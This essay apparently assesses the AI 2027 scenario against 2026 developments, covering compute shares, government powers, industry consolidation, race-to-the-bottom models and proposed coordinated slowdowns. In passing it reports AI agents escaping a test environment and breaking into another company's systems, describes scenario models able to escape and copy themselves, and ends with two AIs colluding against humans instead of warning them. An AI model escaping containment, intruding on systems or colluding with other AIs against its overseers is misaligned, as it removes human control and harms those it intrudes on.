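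Chinese developers kept publishing their best models throughout 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot published both its Kimi K3 models. Some large companies did withhold models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services, though both companies had published weights for earlier models. Google published Gemma 4 in April, but it has only 31 billion parameters. In August 2025 OpenAI published an open model that scored nine points below GPT-5, the closed model it released two days later. Companies can have commercial reasons for these choices, so the choices aren't good evidence that fear of hacking has begun to stop companies from publishing weights.

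People who defend against hackers disagree about whether it matters that open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. AISI takes a position between them. It treats the lag of four to seven months, which is short for a hospital, as a chance for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

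A ban would also hurt trailing companies, which would lose a model they could build on, and outside researchers, who would lose the only near-leading systems whose internals they can study. An American ban would do little to stop Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek from publishing their models' weights, so it would need China's agreement to work. China might have reason to agree if its companies caught up, since they would then be giving away the best models in the world.

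## Whether one company could gain most of the computing power

To build superintelligence before its rivals, a company needs chips as well as ideas, and no company in AI 2027 gets most of the world's AI chips by buying or renting them. OpenBrain reaches a fifth of the world's AI computing power in 2027, and it reaches half only in the Slowdown ending, when the government merges OpenBrain's American rivals into it.

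### How the forecast divides the chips

These figures come from projections by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario. His *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates how many AI chips the world will have and how many each developer will use. It measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, and Dean expects 100 million by December 2027, or growth of about 2.25 times a year.

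That rate combines two trends. Each year, chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful, and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean thinks production can't grow much faster because of shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that connects memory to processors. A few suppliers provide most of both. An AI company that wants its computing power to grow faster than the world's therefore has to outbid others for chips from the same production lines.

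Dean counts owners and users separately, because some AI companies rent nearly everything. At the end of 2027 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each own 18% of the world's AI computing power, and the leading AI company owns only 6%. By use, the leading company has 20%, Google's advanced AI work 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11%, Meta's advanced AI work 6%, and China's about 12%. (The figure for xAI looks too high. Dean assumes that xAI uses exactly the chips it owns, but gives it only 9% as an owner.)

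Computing power is unevenly divided, but no company is close to a monopoly. Google has four fifths as much as the leader, and the leader's four American rivals together have more than twice as much as it does. Dean expects the two or three largest developers to have 15–20% each, and calls the choice of OpenAI as the leader illustrative. So the hardware forecast is compatible with a close race between two or three companies, and OpenBrain's dominance has to come mostly from better algorithms.

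A company with fewer chips can also make up for it by using them differently. Dean expects the leader to use 35% of its computing power for research experiments in late 2027, which is 7% of the world's total. Google could run as many experiments by devoting 44% of its share to them, if it was willing to train less or serve fewer customers.

### What the companies had at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since estimated how much computing power each developer was using. For the world total, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running, and the shares in the table are percentages of that number.

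| Developer | End of 2024 (Dean) | In use, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Share of running chips | End of 2027 (Dean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 1.74 million | 11% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 1.58 million | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 1.19 million | 7% | 11% |
| Meta | 4% | 1.00 million | 6% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 0.62 million | 4% | 12% |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error, since DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. If installation takes six months, every share in the fourth column rises by a third.

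Dean's forecast for the leading company has held up well. He expected it to have about 9% of the world's computing power around the turn of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10–15%. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share grew by about a third. At that rate it would have about 15% at the end of 2026 and 19% at the end of 2027, almost exactly OpenBrain's share in the scenario.

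At the same rate, OpenAI wouldn't have a majority until 2031, after the scenario ends. Epoch AI also doubts that the growth can last. Once the largest developers use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power every year, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

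Epoch AI applies similar arithmetic to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers it expects to grow most. If they start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and their stock grows a third faster than the world's, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Computing power could therefore become highly concentrated with two companies still competing.

Private mergers couldn't have produced a majority at the end of 2025 either, because all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those for ad targeting.

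Google could have taken the largest share without buying another company. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind probably gets less than half. If Google had given all of it to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had a larger share than OpenBrain has in August 2027. This would have meant breaking contracts and giving up a large business, but Google is the only developer with so much hardware it could redirect. In the scenario, Google could only be one of the trailing companies.

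Having more computing power doesn't reliably make a company the leader, at least when the differences are this small. Anthropic had about two thirds as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and got the top score on Epoch's index in June 2026. DeepMind had nearly as much as OpenAI and fell behind both.

### Renting from a rival

Anthropic seems to have grown fastest in 2026. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that it signed about $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) reports that the deals cover 14.8 gigawatts of capacity over the coming years. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.9.

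In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain 6 gigawatts for the same year. They were about right on the leading company's size, but it looks as if two companies will be that large.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also build models that compete with Anthropic's.

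Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX has grown quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). SpaceX described the arrangement as a way to earn money from idle capacity. By November the agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to receive all the capacity in December and to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it. At that rate, a year of payments to SpaceX would be more than five times what Anthropic paid all its cloud suppliers in 2025.

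Elon Musk says Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026), but he is the seller and has an interest in showing strong demand. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google also rents from SpaceX, paying $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice starting in 2027.

Eli Lifland suggested that a leading company could buy chips from companies with worse AI, and this is already happening. The first SpaceX agreement included the whole of Colossus 1, a datacenter with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. A trailing company gave up this hardware because a leading one could pay for it. But xAI is still competing, since SpaceX has also been planning to expand its other large datacenter, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

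Rented capacity is also a less secure advantage than owned capacity. After an initial period, either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice. That is a normal business risk in 2026, but it could decide the race during an intelligence explosion, since OpenBrain takes only three months in the scenario to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a vastly better one. A supplier that saw its customer gaining a large lead could take back the chips during those three months, so the customer would want to buy its own datacenters. Dean expects the leading company to start building its own in late 2026.

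### Why DeepCent stays close and Google doesn't

Gatlen called AI 2027 inconsistent for keeping DeepCent in the race while Anthropic and Google DeepMind drop out. The hardware figures make the objection stronger. In August 2027 DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power, half as much as OpenBrain, and is two months behind. Google has about 16% in Dean's forecast for the end of the year, and Anthropic and xAI each have about as much as DeepCent. AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its lack of computing power. By that reasoning, Google should be the hardest rival for OpenBrain to outpace.

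Theft best explains DeepCent's lead over the American companies, which have similar or better hardware. DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and those companies don't come close to that model until July, about five months later. China later learns the design of Agent-3 as well.

But DeepCent's advantage is temporary. By August, OpenBrain's security has improved, China has lost its last spy, and DeepCent has to train its own models from then on. The American rivals have nearly reached the level of the model that DeepCent stole. A company with Google's share would have 1.6 times as many chips as DeepCent, so it should start gaining on DeepCent in the autumn. The theft explains why DeepCent is in second place in August, but it doesn't explain why nobody in the scenario mentions the third-place company in October.

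China's AI companies also pool their research and hardware from mid-2026, and the country's best researchers gradually join DeepCent. The group uses nearly half of China's computing power at first and almost all of it by August 2027. Pooling matters a great deal to DeepCent, because Dean estimates that China's advanced AI work used only 2% or 3% of the world's computing power in 2024. Even with pooling, DeepCent is only about as large as one big American laboratory. If OpenBrain's American rivals pooled their computing power, they would have more than twice as much as OpenBrain, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why they don't try.

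The real figures for China are lower. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. That is a little over a million H100-equivalents, or about 60% of what OpenAI was using. The scenario's ratio of one half was therefore reasonable for that date if China had pooled all its computing power, but it hadn't. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai were still releasing competing models in 2026. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It may also overstate China's computing power, because Huawei now supplies more of it than Nvidia does, and Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

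Some of the difference is probably due to storytelling, since several American rivals would have complicated every meeting in the second half of 2027. DeepCent also has a role that no American company could fill, because the President can shut down a project in California but not one in China, and China can threaten Taiwan, where TSMC makes most American AI chips. DeepCent would therefore matter to the White House even if Google were closer to OpenBrain. That justifies writing more about DeepCent, but the authors never give it as their reason for dropping Google, and Gatlen's objection is still mostly right about the Race ending.

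### What the Defense Production Act allows

The contingency plan in AI 2027 (2025) and the merger in its Slowdown ending both rely on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years.

The Act lets the President put defence orders first. A company that can fill such an order must accept it and deliver before serving other customers. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, for instance by telling a company to reserve part of its capacity. Other sections let the government pay for new production, demand information, and protect competitors from antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement it has approved. In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to require AI developers to report their largest training runs.

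These powers could help OpenBrain even if the government seized nothing. A defence contractor with a priority order can pass the priority on to its suppliers. OpenBrain has a contract with the Defense Department, so Microsoft, Amazon or Google's cloud business might serve it first. OpenBrain would pay the usual price, and its rivals would wait longer for chips.

The scenario's plans to transfer the rivals' datacenters to OpenBrain go much further. The original Act let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes.

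The Act therefore doesn't plainly allow a President to close a company's research project or make it sell its hardware to a competitor. The most likely legal basis for either order is the power to allocate facilities, whose limits are open to dispute. On a broad reading, a datacenter is a facility and national defence covers nearly anything the President considers urgent, while on a narrow one the President can direct what a facility does but can't transfer it to a new owner. The Act also restricts control over how a material is distributed in the civilian market, unless the President finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence. AI chips might well meet both conditions in 2027. Judges usually defer to the President on defence, but there are few modern cases on allocation for them to follow.

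In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for a different purpose, to make Anthropic accept unrestricted military use of Claude. ExoBrain (2026) reported that the company had until the end of February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon might compel it under the Act or declare it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

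The rules let a supplier turn down a priority order for something it doesn't sell, so the legal difficulty is deciding what counts as Anthropic's product. Anthropic could argue that Claude without its limits on use is a different service, while the government could argue that it is the same model on different terms. Even a complete victory for the Pentagon would have left Anthropic with its staff, models and rented chips, so it would have been a poor precedent for giving them to OpenAI.

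### Whether rivals would give up their chips

Gatlen objects to the merger on political grounds. He argues that Google, Meta and Elon Musk are so influential that a President would not want to anger them by nationalising the industry around one company or combining their teams and hardware. He points to an earlier passage of AI 2027, in which advisers from the technology industry persuade the President not to nationalise OpenBrain because it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." The same advisers would presumably also object to nationalising Google.

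The shares in Dean's forecast show how hard it would be to exempt the powerful companies. To get from 20% to 50%, OpenBrain would need two thirds of the computing power its four large American rivals use. If the President spared Google, OpenBrain would reach only 49%, even with every chip that xAI, Anthropic and Meta have. Anthropic's capacity would be the easiest to take, since the government could move its leases to OpenBrain and the cloud companies would still get their rent. But taking all of it would raise OpenBrain's share only to 31%.

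Musk would be especially hard to force. The American military relies on SpaceX to launch its satellites, and SpaceX also expects to collect about $4 billion a month from Anthropic and Google for computing power. If the government seized SpaceX's datacenters, it would harm an essential supplier and two of that supplier's largest customers.

In the Slowdown ending, the rivals' leaders agree to support the merger in return for concessions, but the hardware they sell would be worth about $450 billion. That figure assumes they sell 30 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 30 million H100-equivalents, at Dean's projected cost of $15,000 each. It is more than four times what he expects the leading company to spend on computing in 2027. Google, Meta and SpaceX all have public shareholders, who could sue directors for selling such assets too cheaply.

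A fair price might make the merger easier than Gatlen supposes. AI 2027 values OpenBrain at $10 trillion by February 2028, so OpenBrain could pay the whole $450 billion in shares and give up less than 5% of the company. If the rivals' models were obsolete, their chips would be worth more to OpenBrain than to the rivals themselves. The rivals' leaders would also get seats on the committee that controls the most powerful AI in the world. Some rivals might then sell willingly, as SpaceX has rented computing power to Anthropic, and the government would have to force only the rest.

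That argument works only if everyone agrees that OpenBrain is far ahead. If three companies were within a month of each other, each would expect to win and none would want to sell. The President would then be choosing the winner, and the losers would have the money, lawyers and allies in Congress to fight the choice. Forced consolidation would therefore be most difficult in a close race, when no company could dominate without it.

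### One champion or several

In 2026 the American government became much more willing to interfere with AI companies, as the threat to Anthropic showed. In June the White House pushed for limits on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026). By October it had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as licensing in practice. The government hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

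So far these powers haven't favoured one company, since the June limits applied to both leaders, but they could. An official who can delay one company's release can give a competitor several weeks, which is as long as most leads on Epoch's index have lasted. If the rules are secret, the delayed company would have trouble proving that it was treated worse.

The administration's plans for promoting AI clearly favour several companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration announced both at the end of September, and that the Vice President praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In November the administration was planning to name more than two dozen "national champions" and help them sell abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*.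 Anthropic was among them, less than nine months after the Pentagon's threat. A company can't rely on support from a government that changes its mind about it this quickly, and OpenBrain needs the President's support from early 2027 until the end of the scenario.

In October, the President also announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported that month. A central office like this could organise a merger if the President wanted one, but its creation doesn't show that he does.

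Government ownership could help one AI developer gain most of the computing power or help keep it spread among several. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. If it bought a large stake in only one AI developer, it would profit when that developer beat its rivals, so officials would have a reason to send the developer contracts and chips. Stakes in several developers would give the government a reason to keep them all in business.

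Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national responsibility rather than leave it to the companies. Better protection at every laboratory would make it harder for a real-world equivalent of DeepCent to catch up by stealing a model. It could also stop techniques from spreading among the American companies, which would help whichever of them was ahead when the new rules took effect.

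Cloud companies may do more than the US government to keep several AI developers competing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon and Google now supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. They can charge more while the two developers compete for capacity than they could if only one remained as a large customer, and a developer that had beaten all its rivals could soon afford to build its own datacenters.

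## How several close competitors would change the race

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and use it to design a system that people can understand, even if the result is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind. If two or three American companies were also a few weeks behind, OpenBrain would lose more by pausing. But the people deciding would probably know more, and more outsiders would be watching them.

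### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes, so it can use its lead for safety work. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but whose goals are still wrong. By January 2028 it has Safer-2, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. OpenBrain therefore needs about three months to regain its October level of capability with a model it can trust. Its two-month lead runs out in December, but it stays in the race because of the hardware it gained from the merger.

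The AI Futures Project's later scenario puts two rivals one month behind OpenBrain. In that scenario, the same pause would use up the lead when OpenBrain had only just finished Safer-1. Anthropic's lead in November 2026 lasted about a week. A lead that short might not give OpenBrain enough time to vet the several dozen outside researchers who join its safety team at the start of the pause.

A pause also sacrifices more progress as research speeds up, so a company loses the least by pausing early, when it has the least evidence that anything is wrong. At September's multiplier of 50, a company that stops for a month gives up 50 months of unaided algorithmic research. At the multiplier of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic in late 2026, it gives up less than two months.

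Slowing down achieves less in a close race. A rival three weeks behind, using similar methods, would probably soon have its own equivalent of Agent-4, with similar faults. OpenBrain could give up first place and the world would still get a misaligned AI from another company.

But the President has power over American companies that he doesn't have over DeepCent. If three of them are a week apart, the leader can pause alone for only a week before it loses its lead. If all three stop together, it can pause for nearly the whole two months that separate it from DeepCent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasoned similarly in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

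Stopping three companies is harder than stopping one. OpenBrain's committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so its decision is close to a coin toss. If three companies each had such a committee and decided independently, all three would stop only about one time in eight. The odds would be better if they all saw the same evidence, and much better if each company had promised to stop as long as the others did.

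### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

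Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

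s = µ / (e × n)

If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is one half with two teams and four fifths with five.

The other columns in the table use the paper's formulas for teams that know more. In every row, µ is 1.

| Hostility (e) | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
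|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' progress. The risk is always lowest when no team knows anything about anyone's progress, including its own.

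When all teams know one another's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by e, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risks to catch up. This formalizes the argument about spending a lead. With µ at 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the winner chooses less safety when there are more teams. Today's AI companies are closer to this case than to ignorance, since they can see one another's benchmark scores and hire one another's staff.

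More teams can also make the race safer in one situation, where skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only the weakest teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### Where real companies differ from the model

The model has only one winner, and the runner-up gets no prize of its own. An early reader of AI 2027, who expected three to six projects to matter instead of two, doubted that companies saw the race that way. To this reader, companies seemed to act as if first place were worth trillions of dollars, but also as if employees of the second- and third-placed companies would each get something like a billion. In the model, that would put e well below 1. The same reader saw only a 20% chance that exactly two projects would be close enough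 to win, and thought that more contenders would make frightening warning signs more likely before it was too late.

This reader suggested that in a winner-take-all race, companies would publish less about their newest techniques and complain more about their competitors' safety. Companies have become more secretive since then. But in September 2026 OpenAI put off that year's stock market listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave unfinished safety work as the reason. A company that equated second place with total defeat would be unlikely to turn down the money. Another reader objected that whoever first reaches superintelligence will have everyone else at its mercy. If the companies come to believe that, they will grow more hostile to each other as the stakes rise.

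The model is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. If two teams both go ahead at a safety level of one half, and either could independently cause a disaster, the risk is 75% instead of 50%. It is more realistic to assume that either team could cause one, because a company a few weeks behind the leader still has its AI system.

In the model, all teams also agree on how dangerous a shortcut is. In reality, the company that worries least may take the most shortcuts and win because of them.

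In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because its teams have no reason to be careful except to avoid disaster, while real companies can also lose customers or lawsuits. Suppose a team that dropped all precautions lost 0.3, whether or not it won, and a team that dropped some lost proportionately less. With five teams and µ and e at 1, safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the same as with two teams and no penalty. A fairly strong liability law could therefore make up for three extra competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to reward caution by making companies compete on safety, but he now thinks the risks also require slower progress.

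The length of the race also matters. In 2020 the computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues modelled a race with many rounds, in which companies that ignore safety may suffer setbacks and be punished. When one company can reach supremacy quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win and leave society worse off, so regulation helps. The same regulation can do harm when supremacy is far off, because society sometimes gains if companies take more risks. The race in AI 2027 is short, so this model supports regulating it.

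### What competition would bring into the open

In January 2027, OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities to about 200 employees and 50 officials, though spies also know. It can keep Agent-2 private because its older models still sell. If rivals were a few weeks behind, OpenBrain would have a strong reason to release Agent-2, and the public would learn early in the year that an AI might be able to escape and copy itself. In the scenario, the public first hears of such dangers in October, when someone leaks a memo about Agent-4.

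Foreign governments would also learn about new models sooner. OpenBrain has promised to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models before deployment, but it counts only outside release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see models that OpenBrain uses only internally. If OpenBrain released a model early, its promise would require it to show the institute that model first.

Moving fast leaves less time for safety testing, though. OpenBrain gives outside evaluators access to Agent-3-mini only a week before its release. They find that, after some extra training, the model can give amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing a bioweapon, and OpenBrain releases it anyway. A close rival would be unlikely to make OpenBrain test for longer.

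Competition did less for openness in 2026 than this argument predicts. Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, says Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew. In the scenario, officials hear about OpenBrain's Agent-2 sooner than that. In September, OpenAI revealed that it had a model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released five days earlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A company that wants to impress customers and investors has a reason to reveal what its secret models can do, even if nobody else can test them.

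With more companies, more people could also raise an alarm. In May 2027 OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might become whistleblowers. It has only about ten alignment researchers with access to its best models. Three such companies would have about thirty, and anyone who lost a job at one could look for work at another.

Employees who have worked at more than one company can compare them. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The heads of the main rival companies endorsed a slower pace that week. One company might have dismissed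 a single resignation as a personal grievance, but that was harder when senior people at its main competitor had the same worry.

Rivals could also check OpenBrain's claims. In August 2027, OpenBrain tells the President that its systems are fully obedient, and nobody outside the company has a comparable model to test. A company with its own version of Agent-4 could repeat the experiment in which added noise improves the AI's alignment work. If it got the same result, OpenBrain's leaders would find it harder to call the evidence circumstantial. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. But either could have refused, and neither got to test the other's unreleased models. A rival might also exaggerate a fault it found, or keep quiet about one that its own model shared.

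### Who has the government's ear

In AI 2027, the trailing companies ask in July 2027 for rules to slow OpenBrain, too late to matter. If they had been only weeks behind, they would probably have had defence contracts and allies in the White House too, and the President would have had less reason to back OpenBrain. The Oversight Committee could hardly have consisted of one company's executives and a few officials if it had been making decisions for three companies.

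Rivalry may produce a deadlock instead of better policy. In 2026 two opposing political groups were spending on American elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated to Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, and Anthropic backed Public First, which favours them. Altman defended Brockman's donations as "fight[ing] back" against competitors, though Transformer points out that Leading the Future came before Public First. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while warning about the dangers of AI.

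The White House didn't give way when the leading companies agreed with one another, either. In early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join it. Companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption to let them slow down together, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In the scenario, OpenBrain alone gets much more from the government than these companies did by acting together.

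### Offers to slow down if others do

Companies' safety policies already took competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models without adequate protections, arguing that stopping would do little good while competitors continued. It said it would still delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. A company with only a week's lead could easily decide that this commitment doesn't apply.

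These changes are the clearest evidence for the pessimistic side, since the companies themselves gave competition as a reason for weakening their promises. Weaker promises make it easier for the companies to take fewer precautions, though they don't prove that the companies did so.

In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that they would prefer a slower pace. Hassabis thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined. As the two described it, each company would slow down if it could be sure the rest would too. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, but the problem they described is easier to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would do best by racing even if it knew that all the others had stopped. If Hassabis and Amodei meant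 what they said, the companies mainly need a way to check on one another.

The offers became more concrete that summer. In July, senior employees of several companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government help. On September 12, Amodei published his proposal, and within nine hours Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported it. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman had told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, possibly together with other companies, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

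Amodei's plan includes checks by outside evaluators, who would get offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic promised to start without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI said it would follow. In AI 2027, an evaluator with that access could have read the memo about Agent-4 in September, before it leaked. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warns that the companies will control this arrangement until they settle and publish its terms (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

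Amodei would also like governments to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself, but he expects this to be difficult. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast loses little strategic advantage. The scenario's numbers support his argument. If every company held its multiplier to 5 instead of 50, a rival that cheated for a month would gain far less, so trusting the others would be less risky for each company.

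A slowdown also tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, which makes some people suspicious of the companies that propose one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objects that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which has trailed the leaders, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). But Musk supported it, although his company was also behind, so a company's position in the race doesn't fully explain its view of a slowdown.

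Antitrust law is a further obstacle. On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that they would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If they win, a company could still pause alone and lose its place in the race, but companies could not agree to pause together so that each keeps its place. The President could probably solve this with the antitrust protection in the Defense Production Act, the law he uses in AI 2027 to shut down OpenBrain's rivals.

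OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios. It didn't wait for its competitors to pause too, and it still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and took the top score on Epoch's index. So a company in a close race can stay competitive after a short, partial pause, at least while AI speeds up research only modestly. This doesn't show that it could stay competitive after losing the three months OpenBrain needs.

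The November models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed no visible slowdown after the September promises. Both companies had probably begun work on those models before September, and Altman had said pacing meant going slower than they otherwise could, not stopping. They might have moved even faster without the promises, but outsiders can't tell. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

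## How several rival AI systems would change the takeover story

In the Race ending of AI 2027, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 is the only one in the world that understands what OpenBrain's Agent-5 is doing in early 2028. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman, but it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. It could warn people, but instead the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

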